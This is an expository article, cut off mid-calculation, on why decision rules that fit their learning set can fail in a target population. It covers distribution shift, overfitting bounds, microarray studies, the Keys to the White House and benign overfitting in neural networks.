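# Learning rules from unrepresentative samples: why a rule that fits its learning set can fail in the population

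## What is a learning set, and when does it fail to represent the population?

A decision rule assigns a case to a class based on the case's observed features. Doctors use such rules to tell the sick from the healthy, and banks use them to predict which applicants will repay a loan. A person or computer program usually builds a rule from past cases whose classes are already known. These cases form the learning set, also called the training set in machine learning. The cases that the rule will later have to classify form the target population. A rule can classify the whole learning set correctly and still do badly in the target population. Researchers in statistics, machine learning, psychology and philosophy have tried to explain when this happens and what to do about it.

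The medical author Lewis Thomas told the story of a physician in a New York hospital in the early twentieth century who was known for recognising typhoid fever in its early stages. The physician believed that the tongue's appearance revealed the disease, and so felt patients' tongues before announcing a diagnosis. The predictions of typhoid always came true because the physician spread the disease by going from one tongue to the next with unwashed hands. Thomas called the physician "a more effective carrier, using only his hands, than Typhoid Mary", the cook who spread the disease without falling ill herself. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015) retell the story in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* as an example of learning from misleading experience.

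The physician's own records could not have revealed the mistake, because they included only patients the physician had touched, and the rule worked for those patients. It would have failed for patients with similar tongues whom nobody had infected, but the physician had no such patients to learn from.

### In-sample error and target error

Here x stands for the features of a case, y for its class and f for the rule, so f(x) is the class the rule assigns. The rule misclassifies a case when f(x) ≠ y. In-sample error is the share of the learning set that the rule misclassifies, and target error is the share of the target population that it misclassifies.

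To compare the two, statisticians treat both groups of cases as draws from probability distributions. Let P be the distribution behind the learning set. It gives the probability that whatever process supplied the learning set will turn up a case with features x and class y. Let Q be the corresponding distribution for the target population. Then

target error = Q(f(x) ≠ y),

which is the probability under Q that the rule is wrong. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, use the standard name "risk" for a probability of misclassification of this sort. The rule has an error under P as well, P(f(x) ≠ y), and this is its error on fresh cases from the same source as the learning set. Recent theory keeps the two apart in the same way. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) defines one error for the source of the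 data and another for the target, and seeks to bound the target error by the source error plus a measure of how far the two distributions differ.

The gap between what the maker of a rule sees and what the maker wants to know then splits into two parts:

target error − in-sample error = (P(f(x) ≠ y) − in-sample error) + (Q(f(x) ≠ y) − P(f(x) ≠ y)).

The first part is the difference between the rule's performance on its own learning set and its performance on fresh cases from the same source. It grows with overfitting, which means fitting accidental features of the learning set that do not recur in new cases. The analyst can estimate it by cross-validation, which involves repeatedly leaving out part of the learning set, rebuilding the rule on the rest and testing it on the part left out. The second part is zero when P and Q are the same. Cross-validation gives no information about it, because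 the cases left out also come from P.

### Small samples and filtered samples

A small random sample of the target population has P equal to Q and misleads only by chance. Suppose a rule fixed in advance is wrong for 20 per cent of the population. In a random sample of 25 cases, the observed error will typically miss that figure by about 8 percentage points in either direction, and in a sample of 2,500 by 0.8 points, because the standard deviation is √(0.2 × 0.8 / n), where n is the sample size. A rule picked because it fitted the sample will also look better than it is, but more cases help with this problem too.

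A filtered sample misleads in a consistent direction because of selection bias, a systematic difference between the learning set and the target population that comes from how cases entered the learning set. Storkey, in the collection *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), gives the example of surveys. An interviewer who stops people in the street tends to miss those who have trouble walking. An interviewer at a railway station meets plenty of leisure travellers, but commuters in a hurry refuse. Doubling the number of interviews at the same station brings in more leisure travellers and leaves commuters just as underrepresented. Lenders have a version of the problem that is harder to escape, as Moreno-Torres and colleagues point out. They find out who repays only among applicants they approved, so applicants rejected under the old rule never appear in the data for the new one.

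### Learning settings and target settings

Hogarth (2002), in *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?*, called a learning environment kind when people get accurate and timely feedback on their judgements, and wicked when feedback is missing or misleading. People in a wicked environment can become confident in wrong judgements. Their own actions may limit the feedback they get, because a person who takes one course of action often cannot find out what the alternative would have brought.

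The 2015 paper instead bases the distinction on how far the information matches between two settings, the one in which a person learns, L, and the one in which the person applies the lesson, T (for target). Hogarth and colleagues list six possibilities and illustrate each with a personnel manager who selects job candidates by a test score.

| Case | Relation of L to T | The personnel manager |
|---|---|---|
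| A (kind) | L and T match exactly | Scores predict job performance perfectly |
| B (kind) | L and T match apart from random error | Scores predict performance imperfectly |
| C (wicked) | L is only a part of T | The firm never hired anyone with a score below 10, so nobody knows how such people perform |
| D (wicked) | T is only a part of L | High scorers have stopped applying, and the manager does not know it |
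| E (wicked) | L and T overlap in part, for systematic reasons | The people hired got special treatment, such as excellent mentors, which raised their performance |
| F (wicked) | L and T have nothing in common | The manager judges by physical appearance, which has no relation to performance |

The two groups differ in whether the mismatch is random or systematic, so a kind environment can still be hard to predict. As Hogarth and colleagues note, if performance on the job depends heavily on luck, the manager in Case B may predict worse than a manager in Case C whose test is a good one. A kind environment is necessary but not sufficient for good judgement, because people can still combine accurate information badly.

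The wicked cases lead to different kinds of errors. In Case C, the manager has to extrapolate. Suppose that performance rises steeply with scores up to 10 and then levels off. The test would look useless among the people the firm hired, and a manager who dropped it for that reason would start hiring the kind of candidates it had screened out. Survivorship bias is a similar problem. Fund companies close their poorly performing mutual funds, so the average past return of the remaining funds overstates the average for all funds.

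Case D seems milder, at least in the paper's version, where the local university has lowered its admission standards and the best graduates no longer come from there. If a given score still means what it used to, the manager's prediction for each applicant remains sound. But the prediction for the whole group is wrong, because the manager expects as many outstanding recruits as last year.

The typhoid physician falls under Case E, with unwashed hands in place of the mentors. The manager has records of ability plus mentoring but reads them as records of ability alone. Case F differs somewhat from the others, because its fault lies in the choice of feature and would remain even if the manager had a complete record of past employees.

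An environment can change over time without being wicked. Someone who has lived through several years can learn the seasons, so next winter's weather won't surprise them even though it differs from today's.

Hogarth and colleagues say that what a person should do about a gap in L depends largely on what the person knows to be missing, but that it is unclear how one ought to correct for missing observations (Case C) or for "unrepresentative learning sets" (Case D). They give this uncertainty as one reason people so often project L onto T unchanged. This seems right for a manager working from memory. Statisticians can correct for filters they understand, but their methods work by giving some observed cases more weight than others, and Case C has no observed low scorers to weight.

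### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

The six cases describe what two settings have in common, but for a rule that works with probabilities, it is more useful to ask which part of the distribution differs. Any difference between P and Q is called a distribution shift (or dataset shift). The probability of a case can be factored as either P(x) P(y | x) or P(y) P(x | y), so P and Q can differ in a few simple ways.

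In covariate shift, the mix of features (which statisticians call covariates) changes while the link from features to class stays the same: P(x) ≠ Q(x), but P(y | x) = Q(y | x). Storkey's example is predicting lung cancer within five years from a person's recent smoking habits. A ban on smoking in public changes how many heavy smokers there are but not the risk of a person who smokes as much as before, so a model that had the risk right at every level of smoking needs no revision. A model that was too simple may fail, because a straight line fitted to a curved relationship can be tolerable where most of the old cases lay and poor where most of the new ones lie. A rule can also fail on kinds of cases that its learning set hardly contained, as when a vision model that learned from daytime images has to work at night, an example from *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI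 and Autonomous Systems* (2025).

In label shift, the class frequencies change but the distribution of features within each class does not, so P(y) ≠ Q(y) while P(x | y) = Q(x | y). Diagnosis is the usual example, because a disease may become more or less common without changing its symptoms. Suppose 80 per cent of patients with flu have a fever, as do 10 per cent of other patients. A clinic collects its learning set at the winter peak, when half of its patients have flu, and adopts the rule "fever means flu". In winter, 89 per cent of feverish patients have flu, and the rule is wrong for 15 per cent of all patients. In summer, when 5 per cent of patients have flu, only 30 per cent of feverish patients have it. The rule's overall error falls to 10.5 per cent, but a doctor who never diagnosed flu would be wrong for only 5 per cent of patients.

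Concept shift is a change in the link between features and class, so that P(y | x) ≠ Q(y | x). In its pure form, the mix of features stays the same. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of an online machine-learning textbook, gives the example of soft drinks in the United States, whose names vary by region, so a rule learned in one region will produce the wrong word in another. Concept shift is the hardest of the three to deal with. In the chapter's extreme example, if all cats counted as dogs from tomorrow and all dogs as cats, the pictures would look the same as before, and nobody could detect the change from new pictures without their labels.

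Selection bias can produce any of these shifts, depending on what the filter responds to. Moreno-Torres and colleagues represent the filter by a variable s that equals 1 for the cases that enter the learning set. The distribution behind the learning set is then the population's distribution, reweighted by each case's chance of entry:

P(x, y) = Q(x, y) × Pr(s = 1 | x, y) / Pr(s = 1).

If every case has the same chance of entering the learning set, P equals Q, however many cases drop out. If the chance depends on the features alone, the result is at most covariate shift. In the personnel manager's Case C, for example, everyone who scored below 10 had no chance of entry. If the chance depends on the class alone, as when researchers economise by sampling one class less often than it occurs, the result is label shift. If it depends on both, it can cause covariate, label and concept shift. In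 Case E, concept shift arose after selection, when mentoring changed the performance that goes with a given score.

Researchers use these terms less consistently than the definitions above suggest. Moreno-Torres and colleagues wrote their paper because researchers were using several names for the same idea and the same name for different ideas. They found published definitions of covariate shift that contradict each other. Their closing summary also misstates label shift, holding P(y | x) fixed when their formal definition holds P(x | y) fixed. They restrict covariate shift to problems in which the features cause the class, and label shift to problems in which the class causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. Many other writers drop this restriction.

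Real shifts can also combine more than one type of change. In 2012 Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside combinations in which both factors of the distribution change at once, because they considered them rarer than the other shifts and, at the time, impossible to solve. That now looks too pessimistic for at least one combination. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) reports that critics find covariate shift and label shift insufficient on their own for common tasks, and analyses a type of shift that arises when one follows the other.

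The kind of shift to expect depends on the data. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), shifts in computer vision are mainly changes in the features, because people label images consistently and will recognize a cat in any lighting. In tables of data about people or firms, the link between features and class often changes too, which the paper attributes to variables missing from the table. Suppose a table used to predict who earns above a certain amount records education and occupation but not the local cost of living. The same education and occupation will go with different earnings in an expensive city and a cheap one. This would appear as a concept shift between the two cities, but it might disappear if the table included the cost of living.

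### Representative of which population?

P is representative only in relation to a particular Q. The personnel manager's files on people who scored above 10 are a good learning set for predicting how next year's recruits will do, if the firm keeps its cut-off and its mentors. The same files are a poor learning set for deciding whether to lower the cut-off, and they would mislead a second firm that uses the same test but offers no mentoring. Hogarth and colleagues make the related point that the manager must have in mind, explicitly or not, some group to which the inference refers (a reference class), and that the same experience can call for different inferences about different groups.

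This applies even to the typhoid physician. As long as the physician kept examining patients in the same way, the predictions would have kept coming true, and by the definitions above the target error would have been as low as the in-sample error. The rule fails when the target is patients the physician has not touched, and that is the target that matters to anyone who wants to know whether tongues reveal typhoid.

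Makers of rules often change the target without collecting new cases. Storkey imagines a camera company that develops pattern-recognition software for its own cameras and then wants to sell it for use on others. In other projects, the learning set never suited the intended target. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a start-up that some of its authors once advised, which was developing a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. The company had blood from patients but struggled to get it from healthy men of the same age, so it asked students on a university campus to donate. A classifier could have told the two groups apart almost perfectly by age, hormone levels, diet, physical activity or alcohol consumption, none of which would separate sick from healthy among the older men the test was meant for.

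The chapter calls this extreme covariate shift. By the stricter definition, it is worse than covariate shift, because the company had filtered on features and class together. Every older man in its learning set was ill, but many of the older men who would take the test would be healthy, so both the mix of features and the link between features and class had changed. The advisers thought conventional methods were unlikely to correct the problem, and the company lost a significant sum.

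## Why is a perfect score on the learning set weak evidence?

The start-up that took blood from students drew its learning set from the wrong population. But even when the learning set is a random sample of the target population, so that P equals Q, an in-sample error of zero can be very weak evidence that the rule will work in that population. The strength of the evidence depends mainly on how many other rules the maker would have been willing to adopt.

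### A rule fixed in advance

Suppose a doctor writes down a rule before seeing any cases, and the rule then classifies 20 randomly chosen cases without a mistake. If the rule is wrong for a share e of the population, it classifies each case correctly with probability 1 − e, and all 20 with probability (1 − e)^20. A rule with an error of 5 per cent would pass this test 36 per cent of the time, and a rule with an error of 10 per cent would pass it 12 per cent of the time. The probability of passing falls to 5 per cent when e is about 13.9 per cent, so 20 correct answers are compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, with a true error of up to about 14 per cent.

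For larger samples the limit is close to 3/n, since −ln 0.05 is about 3. With a hundred cases and no errors it is about 3 per cent, and with three hundred it is about 1 per cent. This is decent evidence, but the calculation holds only if the doctor chose the rule without looking at the cases.

### A rule chosen after seeing the cases

Most people who make rules look at the cases first. Let H be the set of all the rules that the maker would have been prepared to adopt, and |H| the number of rules in it. Any single rule with an error above e fits all n cases with a probability below (1 − e)^n. The probability that at least one of several things happens is never greater than the sum of their separate probabilities, and H contains at most |H| rules with an error above e. Therefore

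Pr(some rule in H with error above e fits all n cases) ≤ |H| (1 − e)^n.

The bound applies to whichever rule the maker chooses, because that rule came from H. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for e gives the limit on the true error. With one rule and 20 cases, the limit is 14 per cent, as before. With a million rules and the same 20 cases, it is 57 per cent, which is too high to be useful because guessing by coin flip has an error rate of only 50 per cent.

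More cases can make up for a wide search. The maker with a million rules needs about 112 cases to get back to 14 per cent. Each further doubling of the number of rules requires only about five more, because the number of cases needed grows with the logarithm of |H|.

The bound can be too pessimistic because it adds up the probabilities as if no two rules ever succeeded together, but the danger can be real. For example, if we test a million worthless rules on 20 cases whose classes come from coin tosses, each rule has a probability of 1/2^20, or about one in 1.05 million, of matching all 20. On average, about one of the million rules will have a perfect record and still be wrong for half of all new cases.

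In practice |H| is hard to know, because H includes rules that the maker never tried but would have adopted if the cases had come out differently. A researcher who tested a single rule, but picked its features after looking at the data, has searched through more than one rule.

### How many labellings can a flat boundary separate?

H is often infinite. For example, a common type of rule multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a cut-off, and the weights can be any numbers. If each case is a point in a space with one dimension per feature, such a rule is a flat boundary (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) with one class on each side.

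There are too many rules here to count, but most differences between them don't change how the n cases are labelled. So we count the different labellings the rules can produce, where a labelling is one way of dividing the n cases between the two classes. The information theorist Thomas Cover published this count in 1965 for boundaries that pass through the origin. His count requires the points to be in general position, which means that no such boundary contains d or more of them, where d is the number of dimensions.

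The count L(n, d) comes from adding the points one at a time. Every labelling that a boundary can already produce carries over to the enlarged set with at least one class for the new point. It carries over with both classes if some boundary that produces it can also pass through the new point, because a slight tilt then puts the point on either side. A boundary that has to pass through a given point has one dimension less to move in, so there are L(n, d − 1) labellings of this kind. Hence

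L(n + 1, d) = L(n, d) + L(n, d − 1),

which is the rule that generates Pascal's triangle, and the solution is

L(n, d) = 2 [C(n − 1, 0) + C(n − 1, 1) + … + C(n − 1, d − 1)],

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. Twenty points have 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible labellings in all.

| Features (d) | Labellings of 20 points that a flat boundary can separate | Share of all labellings |
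|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 0.004% |
| 5 | 10,072 | 1% |
| 10 | 524,288 | 50% |
| 15 | 1,038,504 | 99% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 100% |

If a researcher uses five features to separate 20 patients perfectly, the same result would happen by chance only once in a hundred times. With ten features, it would happen by chance half the time. With 20, perfect separation was certain before the researcher collected any data, whatever the features measured.

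The VC dimension of a class of rules, named after the mathematicians Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the largest number of cases for which the class can produce every possible labelling. It is d for a flat boundary through the origin and, as Dougherty (2001) notes in *Small sample issues for microarray-based classification*, d + 1 for one that can lie anywhere. For infinite classes, it plays much the same role as the logarithm of |H| in the counting bound. Counting adjustable numbers is not a safe substitute. For example, the curves sin(αx) have one adjustable number, α, but an infinite VC dimension, as Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*.

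This theory's guarantees are often too loose to use. Dougherty considers a small neural network with ten inputs and ten neurons, whose VC dimension is at least 100, trained on 5,000 cases. The standard bound on how far the network's expected error exceeds that of the best network of the same design is then greater than 1, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Dougherty adds that this is a worst case over all possible distributions, and that prior knowledge about the problem can greatly reduce the amount of data needed.

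### Perfect classification of random gene profiles

Dougherty wrote for biologists who had begun to use microarrays, devices that measure the activity of thousands of genes in a tissue specimen at once. A typical study had a few dozen specimens, and Dougherty warned that a researcher with so few could find thousands of gene sets with an estimated error of zero.

Simon (2003), in *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data*, quantifies the problem with a simulation. The simulation generated 20 profiles of 6,000 genes each, all from the same distribution, and arbitrarily assigned ten to Class 1 and ten to Class 2. Because the classes did not really differ, any rule could only guess the class of a new profile, and an accurate estimate of its error should have been around 10 out of 20.

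When each rule was tested on its own learning set, it made no errors in 98.2 per cent of the simulated data sets and one error in the rest. This is less surprising given Cover's count, which shows that a flat boundary using any 19 genes can separate 20 profiles in general position, whatever their classes, and the rule-maker had 6,000 genes to choose from.

The second method, which looked more careful, used all 20 profiles to pick the genes that differed most between the classes. It then cross-validated the calculation of the weights, leaving out one profile at a time. This gave zero errors in 90.2 per cent of the data sets. Each left-out profile had already helped to choose the genes, so the rule still depended on that profile's class.

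The median rose to 11 errors only when the simulation repeated the choice of genes each time without the left-out profile. Even then, the results ranged from 0 to 20 errors. Twenty independent coin tosses would almost never come out all heads or all tails, so the 20 predictions must have tended to be right or wrong together, presumably because the rules behind them shared most of their data. An estimate made this way from 20 cases can still be badly wrong in a particular study, though it is no longer biased towards too few errors.

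Simon found the same mistake in published work. In a study of breast cancer, researchers used gene profiles to predict which patients would develop metastases within five years. The flawed method gave 12 errors (27 per cent) among the 44 patients who stayed free of disease, while full cross-validation gave 18 (41 per cent). The researchers reported both figures, but they put the higher one only in an online supplement.

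### The Keys to the White House

Presidential elections are a more familiar example, and one with a public record of later predictions. In *Pattern recognition applied to presidential elections in the United States, 1860-1980* (1981), the historian Allan Lichtman and the geophysicist Vladimir Keilis-Borok adapted a method for predicting earthquakes to elections. Their rule predicts whether the party that holds the White House will keep it, and it treats Democrats and Republicans the same. It uses yes/no questions, such as whether the economy is in recession and whether the sitting president is running again.

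*The 13 Keys to the White House* (2008), an article from the operations research society INFORMS, reports that an algorithm picked the questions from nearly 200. The learning set was the 30 elections from 1860 to 1976. Flinn, who worked with Keilis-Borok at the time, describes the procedure in *Quantative Prediction of Presidential Elections* (1984). For each question, the algorithm compared the share of "yes" answers in elections the incumbent party won with the share in those it lost. It dropped the question if the two shares differed by less than 10 percentage points. The forecast was then based on the number of answers that went against the incumbent party, with every question weighted equally.

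The 1981 version had twelve questions. Lichtman and Keilis-Borok also went through the elections in order, predicting each one from those before it. By Flinn's account, this test gave a wrong answer for 1908, no answer for 1912, and the right answer for every other election. For 1980, they counted ten of the twelve answers against President Carter. Flinn dates the work to early 1979, but the paper came out after Carter had lost.

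The better-known version has thirteen questions, or "keys". *Socio-Economic Predictions* (Keilis-Borok, 2005), a set of lecture notes, gives the answers for each of the 31 elections from 1860 to 1980. The incumbent party won the popular vote whenever five or fewer answers went against it and lost whenever six or more did. The margin was a single answer, since incumbent parties won with five answers against them in 1888 and 1948 and lost with six in 1892 and 1912.

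There are about 6 × 10^18 ways to choose twelve questions out of 200. Each set of twelve can be given one fixed rule, for example that the incumbent party loses if six or more answers go against it. If coin tosses had decided all 30 elections, each rule would have had a chance of 1/2^30, about one in a billion, of matching every result. On average, between five and six billion rules would have matched them all. The existence of twelve questions that fit every election from 1860 to 1976 is therefore no evidence that elections follow a pattern.

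This comparison is somewhat unfair to Lichtman and Keilis-Borok, who did not search through all those sets. Their algorithm assessed the questions one by one, although a later article, INFORMS (2012), describes it as taking the best question first and then whichever improved the predictions most. A fairer comparison applies the one-by-one search to 200 worthless questions. The incumbent party won the popular vote in 18 of the 30 elections and lost it in 12. If the answers to a worthless question split evenly between yes and no, the gap between its share of yes answers in the wins and its share in the losses has a standard deviation of about 19 percentage points. The best twelve of 200 such questions would have an average gap of roughly 40 points, and a simple count of their answers would misclassify only one or two of the 30 elections on average. The thirteen real keys have an average gap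 of 37 points over the same elections in Keilis-Borok's table.

Selection alone could therefore have produced something close to the famous record, but it does not explain one of the keys well. The incumbent party had avoided a serious contest for its nomination in 17 of the 18 elections that it won and in only 2 of the 12 that it lost. A worthless question would do this well about once in 45,000 times, so the best of 200 such questions would do so less than 1 per cent of the time. INFORMS also calls this key the most powerful. The key probably does help predict who will win, and some of the others may too, but the perfect score does not help to identify which of them do.

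The tests also had weaknesses that the counting leaves out. If the twelve questions came from a search of the whole record, as the INFORMS account implies, then testing them on the elections in order repeats the mistake of the microarray researchers who chose their genes first and cross-validated afterwards, because the elections used as tests had already helped to select the questions. Whoever decided whether a candidate of 1884 had been charismatic also knew who had won, which could have influenced the decision.

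In Mind Matters' *P-Hacking* (2024), the economist Gary Smith accuses Lichtman of overfitting by "using so many variables to explain so few presidential elections". Smith also objects to the changes between the two versions, which each gave Lichtman another chance to fit past elections. Lichtman dropped a question about how long the party had been in office, replaced one about its previous share of the vote with one about seats in the House of Representatives, and added two on foreign and military affairs.

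Predictions of later elections are better evidence, because Lichtman made them before the results were in. He usually gets credit for nine correct predictions out of eleven from 1984 to 2024, but which nine depends on whether the keys predict the winner of the popular vote or of the presidency. In 2000 they pointed to Al Gore, who won only the popular vote. In 2016 they pointed to Donald Trump, who won only the presidency. In 2024 they pointed to Kamala Harris, who lost both. If the keys predict the popular vote, they failed in 2016 and 2024, and if they predict the next president, they failed in 2000 and 2024. The count reaches ten only if we judge the 2000 prediction by the popular vote and the 2016 prediction by the presidency.

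Lichtman maintains that there was such a switch. In a reply to critics on the website The Postrider, he wrote that the popular vote had stopped mattering because of the millions of surplus Democratic votes in New York and California, and that his 2016 forecast therefore predicted only the winner. In a September 2016 interview, he had indeed predicted a Trump victory without mentioning the popular vote. On the 2000 election, he argued that Gore was the rightful winner of Florida, citing his own report for the US Commission on Civil Rights and a later statistical analysis of the ballots by the political scientist Walter Mebane.

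The editors replied that in an October 2016 article Lichtman still described the keys as a forecast of the national popular vote and not of the Electoral College, and that they had found no announcement of a change before election day. The Postrider's *Allan Lichtman Says He Changed What the 13 Keys Predicted for 2016* lists similar earlier statements. INFORMS's *Who holds the keys to the White House?* (July 2016) also presented the keys as a forecast of the popular vote. On this evidence, the 2016 forecast looks like a miss. Lichtman may have had good reasons to change the target, but a forecaster who can choose the target after the result is known has one more way to be right.

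Nine correct forecasts out of eleven is better than guessing, since a coin would do at least as well only about 3 per cent of the time. But by the standard applied to the doctor's rule at the start, the true error rate could still be as high as 47 per cent. Smith points out that the polls did equally well from 1984 to 2020, getting nine out of ten right, and suspects that they influenced Lichtman's answers to the more subjective questions. In 2024, different answers to two of three debatable keys would have changed the forecast from Harris to Trump. Lichtman's best reply is that the forecast of Ronald Reagan's re-election dates from April 1982, when Reagan's approval rating was 43 per cent. Polls taken closer to the election cannot explain a forecast made more than two years before it.

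Lichtman attributed the failure in 2024 to unprecedented events. Among other things, he said, the Democrats had publicly rejected their sitting president and chosen a nominee who had not run in any primary. This is a claim of distribution shift, and it could be true. But every election has some feature that no earlier one had, so he could give the same excuse after any miss.

### Neural networks that fit random labels

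Modern neural networks have far more adjustable numbers than learning cases and often fit their learning sets perfectly, yet they still classify new cases well. This is a serious objection to the argument so far, which suggests that we should expect a perfectly fitting rule to fail on new cases if it was found by searching a huge class of rules.

Sterkenburg and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues replaced the correct labels on a standard set of images with random ones, so that there was nothing to learn. Standard networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly but did badly on new images. With the correct labels, the same networks had low error on both the learning set and new images. When the experimenters switched off three common methods for limiting overfitting, the networks did slightly worse on new images but still did well.

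The networks' fit to random labels is evidence that training does not limit them to a much smaller class of rules than their size suggests. If training could reach only a small class, as a theorist could have argued before this result, the networks would have failed to fit those labels.

The result supports the sceptical claim that a perfect score doesn't show whether a network has learned anything, since in-sample error was close to zero either way. But it undermines the claim that a network that fits perfectly, using a rule from an enormous class, must fail on new data. The counting bound never implied that. It limits how likely a bad rule is to fit, and when H is huge, the limit is too loose to support any conclusion about the rule, good or bad. Sterkenburg and colleagues make the corresponding point about the classical theory as a whole. A guarantee that holds under every possible distribution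 requires a class of limited capacity, but a rule can succeed without such a guarantee.

A tighter classical bound would not help either when the labels contain errors. Suppose that even the best possible rule would disagree with 10 per cent of the labels. A network that fits every label in its learning set then has an in-sample error of zero but a true error of at least 10 per cent, and learning from more cases cannot shrink that gap below 10 percentage points.

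When a model fits noisy data perfectly and this does little harm to its predictions on new cases, researchers call it benign overfitting, or benign interpolation. Belkin and colleagues described a related pattern in 2019. As they made a model larger, its error on new cases followed the textbook pattern of falling and then rising, until the model was just large enough to fit the learning set perfectly. Beyond that size the error fell again, sometimes to below its earlier minimum. Critics have argued that this second descent disappears for some of these methods under a better measure of capacity, but their argument does not cover deep networks.

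The clearest explanations concern linear rules that predict a number. Bartlett and colleagues showed in 2021 that the fitted rule can be the sum of a simple part, which does the predicting, and a "spiky" part, which fits the noise. In a toy example, every case has a few useful features and D irrelevant ones, each +1 or −1 at random. To reproduce the noise r in one case's label exactly, the rule can give each irrelevant feature a weight of r/D, with the sign that the feature has in that case. The D contributions then add up to r for that case. For a new case, about half of them are positive and half negative, so they nearly cancel, leaving a total on the order of r/√D. Fitting the noise in n cases therefore shifts a new prediction by about √(n/D) times the typical size of the noise. With 100 cases and a million irrelevant features, the shift is about 1 per cent of that size.

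The rule in this example has memorised every error in its learning set with almost no loss of accuracy on new cases, because D is vastly larger than n. With 100 irrelevant features instead of a million, the estimate rises to the size of the noise itself, and the approximation behind it breaks down. Almost all results on benign overfitting in neural networks similarly require many more dimensions than cases, according to *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026). That paper instead studies data with a fixed number of dimensions, on the grounds that this is often more realistic, and the overfitting it describes is harmful.

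Even with plenty of dimensions, a network needs some tendency to pick a good rule from the many that fit the learning set perfectly. Much recent theory, including work from 2025, attributes this to a built-in preference for simple rules. But Sterkenburg and colleagues object that they know of no theorem linking an individual rule's simplicity to its success on new cases.

All of these explanations assume that new cases come from the same source as the learning set. Sterkenburg and colleagues call this a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature, and say that the debate over benign overfitting is not about it. The noise in the toy calculation cancels because of this assumption. If new cases tended to share the irrelevant features of one mislabelled case, the contributions would add up instead of cancelling, and the rule would repeat that case's error in full. According to *A Function-Space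 Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026), replacing a single learning case can change a perfectly fitting rule noticeably, but when overfitting is benign, the change lies mostly in directions that contribute little to average error under the distribution that supplied the data. A different distribution may give those directions much more weight. For example, a network might fit one mislabelled photograph by relying on a faint smudge in the corner. The error hardly matters if one photograph in 10,000 has such a smudge, but it could ruin the rule for a camera that leaves the smudge on half its pictures.

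Amir (2026), in *On Grokking and the Dynamics of Generalization*, proves a result of this kind for idealised models of training. Grokking is a delay, which researchers first observed on small algorithmic tasks, in which a network fits its learning set early but starts to do well on new cases only much later. The in-sample score stays close to perfect while performance on new cases goes from poor to good. Amir constructs examples in which the delay grows without limit while the eventual improvement becomes almost instantaneous. Amir also gives conditions under which the same course of training succeeds under one distribution of new cases and fails under another. Even a complete record of the training is therefore not enough, in general, to tell whether the network will do well on new cases, because that also depends on where those cases come from.

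## Why does collecting more cases not cure a biased sample?

More cases can cure overfitting, even for someone choosing among a million rules. But they make the rule more reliable only for new cases from the same source. If a filter separates the learning set from the target population, the extra cases pass through the same filter, so the sample stays biased.

### A rule that is never wrong in the sample

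Suppose two traits, A and B, are independent and each occurs in half of the population. A quarter of the population then has both traits, a quarter only A, a quarter only B and a quarter neither. Suppose also that only cases with at least one trait enter the learning set, as might happen at a clinic that treats two unrelated conditions, because people with neither have no reason to come.

Cases enter the learning set only if they have A or B, so every case there without A has B. The rule "no A, therefore B" is never wrong in the sample. In the population, half of the cases without A also lack B, so the rule is wrong half the time.

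A third of the clinic's patients lack A, so 900 records contain about 300 tests of the rule. By the 3/n calculation, 300 tests without an error put the rule's error rate below about 1 per cent. With nine million records, the limit falls to one in a million. Both limits are correct for the clinic's patients but badly wrong for everyone else. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox, after Joseph Berkson, who described it in 1946 using hospital patients.

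A filter that removes most of the exceptions is not much better than one that removes them all. If people with neither condition are 1 per cent as likely to enter the records as everyone else, the rule's observed error settles at about 1 per cent as the records accumulate. The analyst sees some exceptions but cannot tell from the records that 99 out of every 100 are missing.

### The same test in a healthier population

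A filter can also act on the class alone, which produces label shift. Suppose a diagnostic rule flags 90 per cent of people with a disease (its sensitivity) and clears 90 per cent of people without it (its specificity). Its developers recruit 5,000 sick people and 5,000 healthy people. The rule correctly flags 4,500 of the sick and wrongly flags 500 of the healthy, so 90 per cent of the people it flags have the disease.

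Suppose a health service uses the rule to screen a population in which 1 per cent of people have the disease. Among 10,000 people, the rule flags 90 of the 100 who have the disease and 990 of the 9,900 who don't. Only 90 of the 1,080 people flagged, about 8 per cent, have the disease.

A larger study with the same recruitment would only measure the wrong figure more precisely. The estimated share of positive calls that are correct would typically differ from that wrong figure, 90 per cent, by 1.3 percentage points with 1,000 participants and by 0.04 points with a million. The rule's overall error is 10 per cent in both groups, so it doesn't reveal the change. But this problem is easier to fix than the clinic's, since anyone who knows how common the disease is can recalculate the share.

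### How much is a filtered sample worth?

Most filters are less extreme than the clinic's. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for the error that a filter causes in an average. Let G be the outcome of interest for each member of the population, let R be 1 for members in the sample and 0 for the rest, and let f be the fraction of the population in the sample (so f no longer stands for a rule). The sample mean of G is the population mean of R × G, divided by f. Subtracting the population mean of G gives

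sample mean − population mean = Cov(R, G) / f,

where Cov is the covariance across the whole population. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. The standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)), because R is either 0 or 1. If ρ is the correlation between R and G, and σ is the standard deviation of G, then

sample mean − population mean = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

The formula follows from algebra alone, so it holds for any accurately recorded sample, however it was collected. It also covers decision rules, since an error rate is the average of an outcome that equals 1 when the rule is wrong and 0 when it is right. In the clinic example, half of the people without A enter the records, so f is 1/2, and σ is also 1/2. They enter exactly when the rule is right about them, so ρ is −1. The formula gives a difference of −1/2, which matches the observed error of 0 minus the true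 error of 1/2.

Much weaker correlations can still do a lot of damage. Suppose f is 1 per cent and ρ is 0.005. The error is then 0.005 × √99 × σ, or about 0.05σ. A simple random sample of n cases has a typical error of σ/√n, so the two match when

n = f / ((1 − f)ρ²) = 0.01 / (0.99 × 0.000025) ≈ 404.

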